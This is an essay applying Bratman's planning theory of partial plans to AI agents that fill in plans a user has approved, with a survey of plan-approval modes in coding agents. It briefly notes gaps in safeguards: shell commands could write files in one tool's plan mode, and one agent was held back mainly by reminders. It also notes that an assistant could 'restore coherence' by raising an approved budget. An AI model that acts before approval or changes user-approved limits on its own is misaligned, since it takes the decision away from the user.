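# Partial plans and the planning theory of intention applied to AI agents

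## What is a partial plan, and what happens when someone approves one?

The planning theory of intention, developed by the philosopher Michael Bratman in the 1980s, is an account of how people commit themselves to future actions and how those commitments shape what they think and do afterwards. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as elements of partial plans. A partial plan is an adopted plan that settles some matters and leaves others, such as means or timing, for later. Someone who has decided to drive to the coast on Saturday but has not chosen a route has a partial plan.

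Bratman wrote mainly about people who fill in their own plans. AI agents are programs in which a language model acts, for example by editing files, running commands or making bookings. Often an agent drafts a plan, a person (the approver) accepts it, and the agent rather than the person fills in the remaining details while carrying it out.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to organise a team meeting. The assistant does some research and proposes a plan, which the user approves. The plan is to hold a two-day meeting for 20 people in Lyon in the week of 8 March 2027, rent a venue for at most 6,000 euros, bring people by train, and keep the total within 10,000 euros. The assistant still has to choose the venue, the two days, the trains and the caterer. The user may not hear of these choices until after it has made the bookings.

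### Desires, intentions and plans

Before making the request, the user may have wanted conflicting things, such as a meeting in Lyon and a meeting in Lisbon the same week. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and wants to finish a paper today, while knowing that they can't do both. Having both desires is not irrational, but intending to do both would be, because an intention is a settled commitment to act and the person knows that one of the two commitments must fail.

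Bratman also notes that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that they find equally attractive. If Lyon and Lisbon appealed equally to the user, the decision explains why the user now looks up trains to Lyon and ignores flights to Lisbon, because desire alone does not. An intention for the future can also exist before any action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book.

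Some philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, deny that such an intention is a state of mind. They hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little progress they have made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view. A walker intends to go home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. The shortest route is now out of reach, and it is hard to explain how the walker's steps aim at it without mentioning the intention behind them. The example is useful for thinking about plans because an observer who sees only the steps cannot tell that the walker has made a mistake.

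The word "plan" is ambiguous. In a footnote, Bratman distinguishes the state of having a plan from an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, that can describe many people's plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) makes a similar distinction in its design for an artificial agent. The agent has a "plan library" of recipes, which amount to beliefs about which actions would produce which effects under which conditions. The paper reserves the word "plan" for what the agent has adopted. An assistant that knows how to arrange a meeting in Lyon, a meeting in Lisbon and a video call has three recipes, but it has no plan until it adopts one of them.

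The four lines of the Lyon plan are an abstract structure in Bratman's sense. The user's approval changes their standing but not their content. Before approval they are a proposal, and the assistant would do nothing wrong by dropping them for a better one.

### Gaps in time and gaps in structure

Bratman and colleagues describe two ways a plan can be partial. A temporally partial plan accounts for some periods and not for others. In their example, an agent plans to give a lecture, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and collect her child from school, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and collecting her child. A structurally partial plan fixes an end and leaves open the means to it. The same agent may decide to pick up the book but put off deciding which route to take to the shop and which credit card to pay with. Her later decision to pay with her MasterCard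 is a refinement, which means that it fills a gap in the plan without changing anything already settled. If the gap is large, she may fill it with a sub-plan, a more specific plan for carrying out part of the larger one.

The Lyon plan has gaps in both time and structure. It covers two days of one week and leaves the rest of that week, including the evenings, unplanned. It also commits the assistant to renting a venue and bringing people by train, but doesn't specify which venue or train. The open choice of days is closer to a gap in structure than a gap in time, because the plan already includes the meeting and only leaves open which days it will take place.

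Agents adopt incomplete plans partly because thinking takes time. Real agents lack the computing power to work out their best course of action afresh at every instant, and Bratman and colleagues point out that the longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change and undermine their starting assumptions. Adopting a plan reduces this work. Once the user has settled on Lyon, nobody needs to keep comparing cities, and the assistant can turn to the narrower problem of finding a room there. In *A Planning Agent’s Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) writes that prior partial plans settle practical issues, pose problems of means, and filter the solutions to those problems.

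Agents also know too little about the future for a complete plan to be worth the trouble. In December the assistant cannot know who will fall ill in March or whether a train operator will change its timetable. A plan that named every seat would probably need redoing, but waiting for all the facts would be no better, because 20 people have to keep the week free. "Lyon, that week, by train" is enough for them to arrange their own affairs around, and Bratman regards such coordination, over time and between people, as a large part of what plans are for.

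Gaps in a plan also prevent needless conflicts. Bratman and colleagues observe that a plan to spend all of one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy the book, because a credit card would do. Similarly, in the Lyon plan, a venue at the full 6,000 euros leaves 4,000 for everything else, or 200 euros a head, while a venue at 4,000 leaves 300 a head. Expensive train tickets are a reason to look for a cheaper venue while that choice is still open, but they may put the plan over budget if the assistant has already signed for the most expensive venue allowed.

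Older planning programs, such as the hierarchical planner NOAH, had used partial plans only as stages toward a finished plan. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent should act on plans that still had gaps in them. Bratman's norms require such an agent to fill the gaps in time, keep its plans consistent and not reopen them without cause.

People who approve an agent's actions have limited attention. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent Claude Code that when they approve actions one at a time, after the tenth approval "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through". Reading one plan instead of forty separate requests saves the user attention, much as planning saves Bratman's planner thought, but it also means the user never looks at most of the decisions.

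### How approval works in current coding agents

Coding agents offer the clearest examples of approval because their makers have made it an explicit step and documented it. In Claude Code's "plan mode", according to Anthropic, the agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but does not edit the user's source code. Claude Code blocks such edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made available a mode that bypasses permission checks.

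When the plan is ready, the agent calls a tool that presents it to the user. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists this tool as needing the user's permission, whereas the agent can enter plan mode without asking. The user then has three main choices. They can approve the plan and let the agent continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place; approve the plan and check each edit by hand; or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

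Approving a plan in Claude Code therefore also moves the session into a different permission mode, so that the agent can start editing. Approval takes little effort. Anthropic notes that Shift+Tab, which normally switches between modes, approves the plan if the user presses it at the approval prompt.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, keeps the two jobs further apart. *Plan work with agents in VS Code* tells users that "Approving a plan and approving tool actions are separate decisions." Depending on the session, the user can approve the plan and start work, approve it without executing anything, let the agent continue autonomously, or reject it. The editor disables approval while the user has unsubmitted comments. Approving without executing is of some theoretical interest because it lets a person accept a plan without granting any new powers.

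Other products follow a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a mode in which the agent gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it implements anything, and Cursor's *Plan Mode* ends with a plan that the user can edit and then click to build. When a user approves a plan in Gemini CLI, which Google has replaced with Antigravity CLI for its unpaid and Google One users, the tool records the approval and switches the session to the user's chosen approval mode. If the user rejects the plan, the agent stays in plan mode and the model receives the user's feedback, according to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*.

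Some of these tools don't fully enforce the ban on acting before approval. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, its agent may edit only the plan file until the user approves, but this restriction applies to the editing tools and not to the shell, so a shell command can still write to other files. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the software developer Armin Ronacher found that in late 2025 Claude Code's editing tool remained available throughout plan mode, and that it was mainly repeated written reminders that kept the agent from using it. Anthropic's current documentation describes a firmer block.

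Anthropic advises users to skip the plan if they could describe the change in one sentence, and to plan when they are unsure of the approach or when the change affects several files. The tasks that call for a plan are also those where the agent is likely to face choices that nobody foresaw.

### What approval records and what it leaves open

The main record of an approval is the text of the plan. Ronacher found that a plan in Claude Code was just a Markdown file, meaning plain text with simple formatting. Such a file has no field to mark a line as a strict limit, an estimate or a passing suggestion, and "Bring people by train" could be any of these. The instructions Ronacher found also told the model to include only its recommended approach. If the assistant in the Lyon case had considered and rejected two half-day meetings in different cities, the user would not learn of it from the plan.

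The record can also be short-lived. As of November 2026, Anthropic says that Claude Code, by default, automatically deletes plan files once they are more than 30 days old. If the user approved the Lyon plan in Claude Code in early December and kept no other copy, Claude Code would delete the file in January, two months before the meeting.

Organisations can keep a fuller record. Anthropic's lesson for engineering teams, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, advises them to store the approved plan alongside the code, log who accepted it, and later compare the finished change with it. If the work departs from the plan, the team updates the plan in the same step. The lesson includes a sample plan for a page where customers can check the status of an insurance claim. The plan lists the three files involved, the order of work and the tests that will prove the result. It also notes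 that an existing service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the new page "must cache" (keep copies of earlier answers). It doesn't specify how long to keep them, which could matter a good deal to a customer who sees an outdated status. Anthropic wants plans detailed enough for an engineer who never saw the conversation to carry them out, but even a plan that meets this standard has structural gaps.

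Microsoft asks reviewers to check that a plan makes its unresolved choices explicit. This helps with gaps somebody has noticed. The user in the Lyon case knows there is no venue yet, but may not have thought about whether the 10,000 euros include hotel rooms, or whether the assistant may pay a non-refundable deposit.

In practice the agent fills most of these gaps itself. Anthropic says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly call for it. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocks those that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile content. This is a sensible defence against dangerous actions, but it is not designed to work out which of two harmless venues the user would have wanted. An optional setting also lets the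 user clear the planning conversation when approving a plan. If the user had said during planning that the venue should be near the station, and the plan did not include that requirement, the agent would continue without it once the conversation was cleared.

A fully detailed plan that satisfies everything in a partial plan is called a completion of it, and even a short plan can have many. Suppose that three venues in Lyon cost less than 6,000 euros, that the meeting can take place on any of the four pairs of consecutive weekdays, and that two caterers are free. That makes 24 combinations, not counting the choice of trains, although the overall budget may rule some out. The user approved four lines of text and saw none of these combinations. What does the approval bind the assistant to, and which ways of filling the gaps has the user accepted?

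## What does a partial plan commit its maker to?

In the Lyon case, one party approves a plan and another fills it in. A plan's commitments are easier to see when one person does both. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of a traveller who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month. Because he has this plan, he looks for an airline ticket and disregards tickets to Paris. He leaves some questions for later, such as how to get from the airport to his sister's house, and trusts himself to settle them in time.

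Bratman holds that norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability apply to a partial plan. Someone who breaks these norms can be criticized as irrational, even if he has wronged nobody.

### Consistency

Bratman defined two grades of consistency in *Two Faces of Intention*. An agent's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all belong to one overall plan that is internally consistent, which means roughly that the whole plan could come about. They are strongly consistent if they could all belong to one overall plan that could come about while the agent's beliefs are true. The norm requires strong consistency, so there must be at least one possible course of events in which the agent does everything it intends and all its beliefs are true.

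Suppose the traveller intends to have lunch with his sister on Saturday and to hear a concert in Chicago that evening. These intentions are weakly consistent, because planes fly between the two cities. But they are not strongly consistent if he believes no flight would get him there in time. He would still be making a mistake if he had misread the timetable and a suitable flight existed, because the norm requires his plans to fit the world as he believes it to be.

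The norm applies to all of his plans together, not just to each pair. If he has $1,000 and plans to spend $400 on the flight, $350 on a bicycle and $350 on a coat, he can afford any two of these but not all three. Backup plans are easier to make consistent because Bratman treats a conditional intention as fulfilled when its condition doesn't hold. The traveller can therefore consistently plan to take a taxi if it rains and the subway if it doesn't.

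When someone fills in the details of a partial plan, the need to stay consistent with their other plans rules out some options. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman describes a man who plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and needs to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can't consider it. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

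Bratman argues that people can try for two things they know they can't both have without breaching the consistency norm. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two difficult video games at once and tries to hit a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the player knows that the machines are linked so that no one can hit both. Trying at both games is sensible. Bratman concludes that the player intends to try for each target without intending to hit either, so the player's intentions don't conflict.

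According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that this account introduces extra intention-like states. Another view is that the player does intend to hit both targets, and that the norm of consistency can give way when there is good reason. On either view, the traveller may join the standby lists for two flights, and the assistant in the Lyon case may ask three venues for quotes, but this permission does not extend to signing contracts with two venues for the same days.

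### Means-end coherence

Means-end coherence requires the traveller to fill in his plan to get to Boston. Consistency alone would not make him do this, since a plan with no details conflicts with very little. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, someone who intends an end E, and believes that intending a means M is necessary to achieve E, must also intend M.

Bratman's 1992 paper is more exact about timing. It requires sub-plans "at least as extensive as you believe is now required", and the word "now" permits delay. The traveller is incoherent only if he intends to go to Boston, believes that he must already have settled some further matter to get there, and has not settled it. Each gap in his plan therefore has its own deadline. If he thinks the last affordable seats will sell out on Friday, he has until Friday to choose a flight, but he can wait until he lands to arrange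 the journey from the airport, because there will be taxis outside the terminal.

The norm requires the traveller to settle on some way of reaching the house, but the subway would do as well as a taxi. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, defends a deliberately weak version of the principle. People do not violate it by passing over one adequate means if they take another that is equally good.

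Coherence also gives the traveller a problem to solve. Because he plans to go to Boston, he needs to work out how to get there, and an option is relevant if it would help him do that. Comparing fares would be pointless if he had no such plan. Solving this problem then raises others. If he books a seat on the 9 a.m. flight, he has to find a way to reach the airport early in the morning.

This is more than many philosophers ask of a rational agent. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, contrasts his norms with a bare requirement of means-end consistency. Someone breaks the bare requirement by holding on to a goal while refusing to adopt a means that is clearly necessary for it. A planner in Bratman's sense must also have workable subsidiary plans that he can carry out together and that make sense given his other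 beliefs.

Suppose the traveller now learns that the only flight costs $1,200. He intends to go, believes going requires buying this ticket, and doesn't intend to buy it. He can become coherent by deciding to buy the ticket or by giving up the trip. Following the philosopher John Broome, Bratman came to accept that the norm has "wide scope", meaning that it forbids the combination of attitudes without requiring any particular one to change. Changing the belief would also remove the incoherence, though the traveller can't reasonably do that just because the fare is inconvenient. Consistency works the same way. If lunch in Boston conflicts with a concert in Chicago, he can cancel either one.

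### Stability

If these were the only norms, the traveller could drop the Boston plan whenever it became slightly awkward. The norm of stability makes that harder. Bratman describes it as rational pressure against reconsidering earlier plans without new information. In his 1987 book, he calls intentions "defeasible defaults", which a person keeps unless something comes up, and he allows for degrees of firmness. Makowski (2016) relates in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that one planner might reopen a plan when things differ slightly from what he expected, while another might do so only after something like an earthquake.

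Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of action, instead compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement about what to do given what the agent now believes. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent generally has no reason to act as he intended. Bratman thinks this ignores the difficulty of making a new plan. Someone who has decided to go to the theatre may find on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. By then he may have arranged his evening around the play, and working out an alternative would take time and could upset those arrangements. It can be reasonable for him to buy the ticket without reconsidering, even if reconsidering would have changed his mind.

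Makowski lists three supports that Bratman gives for the stability of plans. Acting on a plan changes the world in ways that make it more sensible to continue, as when the traveller has already paid for his flight. Reconsidering uses up time and attention. And because people can't stop to deliberate about whether to deliberate, they rely on habits, which mostly favour carrying on. Makowski thinks this puts too much weight on inertia and proposes adding a norm of "plasticity", which asks planners to keep their plans flexible in unstable surroundings.

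Consistency limits how stable a plan can rationally be. If a storm closes every route to Boston and the traveller comes to believe he can't get there, he can't rationally go on intending to. Short of that, whether he reconsiders the trip depends largely on his policy for reopening plans.

### Can an intention create a reason?

"Bootstrapping", a problem that Rippon traces to a 1981 paper by Bratman, is the standard objection to explaining all of this by saying that deciding to do something gives a person a reason to do it. On that explanation, the traveller should buy a ticket because he has decided to go. But suppose he decides to drive to Boston through a blizzard, although everything he knows counts against it. If the decision itself gave him a reason, he would have improved the case for a foolish journey simply by deciding to make it. Where the reasons for and against are nearly equal,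 a bad decision could supply the reason that justifies it.

Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds it incredible that people could give themselves a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, likewise denies that having a goal is or provides a reason. Treating an intention as a reason also makes it hard to explain why means-end coherence is a strict demand, since reasons are weighed against other reasons. If the traveller still intends to go, knows he must buy a ticket today and decides not to, he violates that demand however he weighed his reasons.

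Some philosophers still give intentions a smaller role as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Bratman's objection leaves room for intentions to provide reasons for actions that would be rational anyway. A decision might then strengthen the case for one of two equally good trips, but it could not justify driving into a blizzard.

In *Are Intentions Reasons?*, Broome (2001) argues that an intention places its holder under a rational requirement rather than giving him a reason to act. Similarly, someone who believes that all swans are white, and that the bird in front of him is a swan, is irrational if he denies that the bird is white. He may still have no good reason to think it is white, since he may have had no good grounds for believing that all swans are. In the same way, rationality requires the traveller not to intend to drive through the blizzard while refusing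 to take the necessary steps. This requirement gives him no reason to get into the car, and he can satisfy it by giving up the intention and staying at home.

Broome's reply deals with bootstrapping, but it allows a person to abandon an intention without any reason to do so. Suppose the traveller could visit either his sister in Boston or his brother in Chicago, and the visits are so different that a few hundred dollars wouldn't settle the choice. He buys a non-refundable ticket to Boston for $300, changes his mind for no particular reason, and buys one to Chicago. His plans were consistent and coherent at every moment, but he is $300 poorer than if he had chosen Chicago at the start. If he has violated a norm, it must be one about how his plans fit together over time.

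### Why the norms bind

Even if rationality requires coherence, there is still the question of why coherence matters. Bratman's original answer was pragmatic. He argued that people get more of what they want over the long run if their plans are consistent, coherent and fairly stable, because they have limited capacity to think and need to coordinate. They adopt partial plans for the same reasons.

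This explains why it is good to be a planner, but its implications for a particular case are less clear. Suppose the traveller has booked refundable trips to Boston and Paris for the same week, intends to take both, and will notice the conflict before he loses anything. The general usefulness of consistency does not show what is wrong with him on this occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the problem with one that faces rule-utilitarians, who justify a rule by its good effects and then have to say why anyone should follow it when breaking it would do more good. If the rule's benefits justify every act that falls under it, intentions generate reasons again and bootstrapping returns. If they don't, people may have good reason to cultivate a habit of irrational thinking.

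Cognitivists try to explain the norms on intention by the norms on belief. Kieran Setiya and David Velleman hold, in different versions, that to intend something is at least partly to believe one will do it. This fits how people talk. "I intend to go to Boston, but I might not go" sounds odd, and the natural way to express the intention is "I'm going to Boston". On this view, someone who intends to be in Boston and Paris on the same day believes he will be in both and also believes this is impossible, so his beliefs contradict each other.

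Explaining means-end coherence takes a few more steps. The traveller believes that he will go to Boston, and that he will go only if he intends to buy a ticket. If he doesn't intend to buy one, and knows it, he has three beliefs that cannot all be true. This inconsistency is already a fault in his beliefs, so the cognitivist needs no separate norm for plans and no reason that comes from intending.

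The weak point is the assumption that the traveller knows what he intends. If he wrongly thinks he intends to buy a ticket, his beliefs are consistent, but his plan still lacks a means of carrying it out. People also seem able to intend things they doubt they will achieve, as when the traveller plans to go to Boston while thinking that a strike will probably ground his flight. Philosophers are still developing the approach. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* pursues the more ambitious project of reducing the whole faculty of practical reason to a faculty of theoretical reason.

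Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that there is anything here to explain. Raz (2005) gave their view its label in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. If visiting his sister is worthwhile, the traveller's reasons for the visit are also reasons to buy a ticket. If the visit is a bad idea, he has no reason to buy one, and his mistake was to intend the visit at all. In both cases, someone who intends the trip but won't take the means has responded badly to his reasons, and we need not also charge him with incoherence. Kolodny suggested that to care about coherence for its own sake is to care about "psychic tidiness". According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of a wider worry about whether coherence of any kind matters in itself.

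Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees with Raz that taking the means to one's ends is part of functioning well as an agent, but argues that this does not account for the full force of the demand to do so. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that theories which derive reasons for means directly from reasons for ends have unacceptable implications when an agent chooses between several acceptable options. The traveller's reasons for seeing his brother support buying a ticket to Chicago, and his reasons for seeing his sister support buying one to Boston. Once he has decided on Boston, a ticket to Chicago would be a waste of money, although his reasons for seeing his brother have not changed. A theory that considers only the merits of the two visits cannot explain what difference the decision made. White also rejects the idea that an intention matters because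 it predicts what the agent will do later.

This is a serious problem for the sceptical view as an account of partial plans, because most gaps in such plans can be filled in several acceptable ways. It suggests that the intention itself has to play some part in the explanation, though it doesn't show that Bratman's norms are the right solution.

Bratman later argues, in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), that there is normally a reason of self-governance to conform to the norms in the particular case. To govern its own life, a planning agent needs a standpoint from which to act, and its plans help make up that standpoint. A traveller who intends to be in both Boston and Paris for the same week has no single position on where he will be, so neither trip would fully express what he has decided. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) extends the argument to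 self-governance over time and arrives at what he calls "a modest plan conservatism". On this view, the traveller who paid for two tickets directed his own life poorly by drifting from one plan to the other.

Setiya raised a form of the bootstrapping objection against such views. Suppose the traveller has an intention that he cannot give up. He can then become coherent only by taking the means, so any reason to be coherent seems to become a reason to take them, however bad the plan is. A defender of self-governance can answer that someone in this condition isn't governing himself, and so has no reason of this kind to carry on. Another worry is that the account wrongly implies that deeply mixed feelings about a trip are irrational, because a person who has them may lack a unified standpoint on it.

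The Metapsychology reviewer of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* finds little fault with what Bratman says about self-governance but doubts that it is needed to justify consistency, since pragmatic considerations seem sufficient. That seems right for most purposes. Someone who repeatedly plans to be in two cities at once will lose money and let people down, which is reason enough to keep plans consistent. The appeal to self-governance matters mainly in the rare case where inconsistent plans would have no bad consequences.

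### Which defences carry over to an artificial agent?

Four years after he and his colleagues published their design for an artificial agent, Bratman suggested at the end of his 1992 paper that the pragmatic defence may work better for machines than for people. His example is Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes some sickness but isn't lethal, and the money arrives in the morning, before it is time to drink.

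Edward McClennen argued that a rational person would adopt a policy of sticking to such intentions, form the intention, collect the money and drink. Bratman disagrees because, by the afternoon, the person would know that drinking could only make them sick, and someone who had adopted the policy for its good results could hardly ignore this. A machine's designer, by contrast, can build in whichever policy works best over the long run without being the one who has to drink. The difference is smaller for an agent that can reason about its own instructions, since it may consider whether a rule still serves its purpose in a particular case.

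The argument that plans save deliberation applies less well to AI agents. A person might need an evening to compare every combination of venue, dates and caterer for the Lyon meeting, but a program could do it in moments and repeat it whenever a price changed. Saving thought is then a weak reason to leave a question closed. Some other costs of changing a plan remain, such as a lost deposit.

The argument from coordination is stronger because it rests on other people's needs. Bratman gives the example of two friends who plan to have lunch. If one knows that the other rarely reopens such plans, she will be more willing to make them and to go out of her way to keep them. This is true however quickly her friend can think. Suppose the assistant moves the meeting from Lyon to Lisbon on Tuesday because fares have fallen, and back to Lyon on Thursday because they have risen. Each change might look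 like an improvement, but 20 people have to rearrange their week twice, and they will learn not to rely on the next announcement. A faster agent could change the plan even more often. These people also need the assistant's plans to be consistent, and the gaps filled in time for them to book their own travel.

Cognitivism applies to an artificial agent only if the agent's plans involve beliefs about what it will do. A program could store its plans separately from its predictions, so two of its plans could conflict without any conflict among its beliefs. The argument from self-governance applies only if the agent has a standpoint of its own and it matters whether the agent acts from it. We can want an assistant that doesn't book two venues without settling either question. Raz and Kolodny's view transfers easily, because the reasons for holding the meeting are reasons for renting a room whoever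 does the renting. But it still has trouble with ties. If 24 combinations are equally good, the merits of the meeting don't explain why the assistant should book a caterer for the days it has already chosen.

The pragmatic case for the norms therefore applies to the assistant, at least where other people depend on its plans, but the norms require less of it than the user might expect. Suppose it finds that no venue in Lyon costs less than 6,000 euros. It could restore coherence by cancelling the meeting or by raising the limit to 7,000. Either change would satisfy the norms of consistency and coherence. A traveller planning his own trip may make that kind of choice himself, but here the user approved both the meeting and the limit.

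## How does an artificial agent fill in a partial plan?

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for an artificial agent that meets Bratman's norms for plans. Later writers call it IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It specifies the parts such an agent needs and how they work together, but leaves open the methods inside most of them.

The design joins two lines of research. AI planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, while decision theorists took a list of options as given and asked which was best. An agent acting in the world has to both find options and choose among them.

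### Stores and processes

The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, a plan library of recipes, and the plans it has adopted. Four processes work on this information: a means-end reasoner, an opportunity analyser, a filtering process, and a deliberation process.

Suppose the agent has decided to read a certain book today. The means-end reasoner takes this partial plan and proposes ways to get the book, such as borrowing it from the library or buying it at the bookshop. It may do this at any time, but must do so once the plan is in danger of becoming means-end incoherent.

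The opportunity analyser proposes options that are not means to anything the agent already intends. It does this when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, which may be an opportunity or a threat. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, gives the example of a Mars rover that observes an interesting rock on its way to collect several other samples. A means-end reasoner would not have proposed this rock, because no existing plan called for it. Before adding it to the trip, the rover has to work out whether it can reach the rock and has room for it in its container.

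In the 1988 design, a compatibility filter checks each proposed option against the agent's existing plans. Options that pass go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other. The design doesn't specify how the agent does this, but Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, assumes for the sake of argument that it calculates the expected value of each option. Deliberation produces a new intention, which the agent adds to its plans. The new intention may have gaps of its own, so the means-end reasoner runs again.

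### The bookshop example

Suppose the agent has adopted the two plans mentioned earlier, to spend all its cash at lunch and to buy a book, and must now decide how to pay for the book. The means-end reasoner proposes cash, Visa and MasterCard. The compatibility filter removes cash, because lunch will use it up, and the agent deliberates only between the two cards. It never has to weigh paying for the book in cash against spending the cash at lunch.

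If the agent had first decided to pay for the book in cash, the filter would have removed the expensive lunch instead. The order in which an agent fills the gaps in its plan therefore affects which options it later considers. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a later panel discussion published by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Pollack argues that agents of this type must be able to commit to partial plans, because complete ones would filter out too much.

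Pollack adds that such agents need a way to decide when to fill in more detail, and that to her knowledge nobody had yet investigated this. Means-end coherence sets only the latest time for filling a gap. If the bookshop accepts only cash, the agent would have done better to look into payment before settling on lunch, because it now has to get the book some other way or reconsider the lunch plan.

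### Why the filter has to be cheap

The filter is meant to save the agent from deliberating about every option. Bratman and colleagues therefore require that checking an option against existing plans take less computation than weighing its merits, since otherwise filtering would save no computation.

One way to do this is to check only for conflicts that are easy to detect. The filter could rule out options whose times and places conflict with those of actions the agent already intends. For an important class of such cases, a known algorithm can check the time intervals in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An agent with a meeting from two to three could then quickly discard a lecture at half past two.

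This filter would miss the conflict over cash, because lunch at noon doesn't overlap with a visit to the bookshop at four. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it sometimes lets through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans, and "clogged" if it sometimes blocks options that are compatible. A filter with the crude rule that the agent can't buy anything after spending its cash would be clogged, because it would also block purchases by credit card. Bratman and colleagues think imperfect filters can still be useful.

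When a filter leaks, the agent may still detect the conflict while deliberating about the bad option, but when it clogs, the agent normally never considers the good option. For example, an assistant that wrongly treated every venue without a listed price as over budget would book a venue with a listed price, and its user would have no sign of the mistake.

A separate filter makes sense only if deliberation takes a lot of computation. Choosing among 24 combinations of venue, dates and caterer, as in the Lyon case, does not. Cariani accepts that a two-layer design is unnecessary where computing power is effectively unlimited for the task, but argues that much ordinary planning is too open-ended to meet that condition. Examples include choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and finishing a half-written script. Even the Lyon task becomes open-ended if the assistant may also ask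 whether the team should meet somewhere else, or at all.

### The filter override

An agent with only a compatibility filter would never consider giving up a plan for something better. The design therefore includes a filter override, which sets the conditions under which the agent suspends part of an existing plan and weighs it against an incompatible option. The override runs in parallel with the compatibility filter.

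Cariani gives the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in the Washington area on the same dates. The concert conflicts with the trip, so by default the planner ignores it. If the concert triggers the override, the planner deliberates about which event to attend. This reconsideration may end with the planner keeping the original trip. If the planner chooses the concert, they also have to revise related plans, for instance by cancelling the hotel.

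Bratman and colleagues describe five situations that follow when the agent thinks of an option or its surroundings present one. If the option fits the agent's plans, the agent deliberates about it. If it doesn't fit but triggers the override, the agent still deliberates, and either changes its plan or keeps it. If it doesn't fit and doesn't trigger the override, the agent ignores it. Ignored options fall into two groups, depending on whether deliberation would have changed the plan. An observer who knew the agent's beliefs and desires could work out which group an option belongs to.

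They illustrate the incompatible options with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty video display. It assumes the picture tube has burned out and brings a replacement.

- Rosie finds that the contrast is turned down. Turning it up is incompatible with replacing the tube, but the option triggers the override, and Rosie drops the replacement.
- Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable and reconsiders. Because the tube is old and likely to fail again, Rosie keeps to the plan of replacing it.
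- Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind at the site, ignores it and installs the one it brought. That one is better, so deliberation would have changed nothing.
- Rosie ignores the spare tube, but this time the spare is slightly better, so deliberation would have led to a change.

Even in the last case, Rosie may have acted sensibly, since comparing tubes takes time that it could spend on the next repair. A designer has to consider the time such comparisons take when deciding how sensitive to make the override.

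No override can always be right while using little computation. Cariani points out that if an override let through only the options that deliberation would go on to choose, deliberation would be unnecessary. Bratman and colleagues similarly remark that if an agent reopened its plans only when a worthwhile change would result, its designer might as well have it adopt the new option immediately.

An agent has to drop a plan when it comes to believe the plan can no longer succeed. If the plan was part of a larger one, the larger plan now has a gap, and the means-end reasoner looks for another way to fill it. If it wasn't, the desire behind it may remain and lead to a new plan when an opportunity arises. Bratman and colleagues leave open how the agent should monitor its plans for such failures.

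### Acting before the plan is complete

Most planning programs of the time built a plan first and then carried it out. According to Bratman and colleagues, the designers assumed that conditions would not change before execution began, and often that nobody else was acting in the same environment. Some programs could monitor execution and replan when something went wrong, but they treated the world as unchanging while they replanned.

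Even a planner that used partial plans as intermediate steps, such as NOAH, would have filled in both "rent a venue" and "bring people by train" before anyone acted on either. An agent of the 1988 type, however, could announce the week to the 20 participants on the first day and look for a venue afterwards. If a venue closed in the meantime, the agent would have no booking to cancel.

### Intention as a goal that persists

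Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque approached intention through logic. Instead of describing the parts of an agent, Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specify the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the central definition, which says what it is for an agent x to have a persistent goal p for a reason q:

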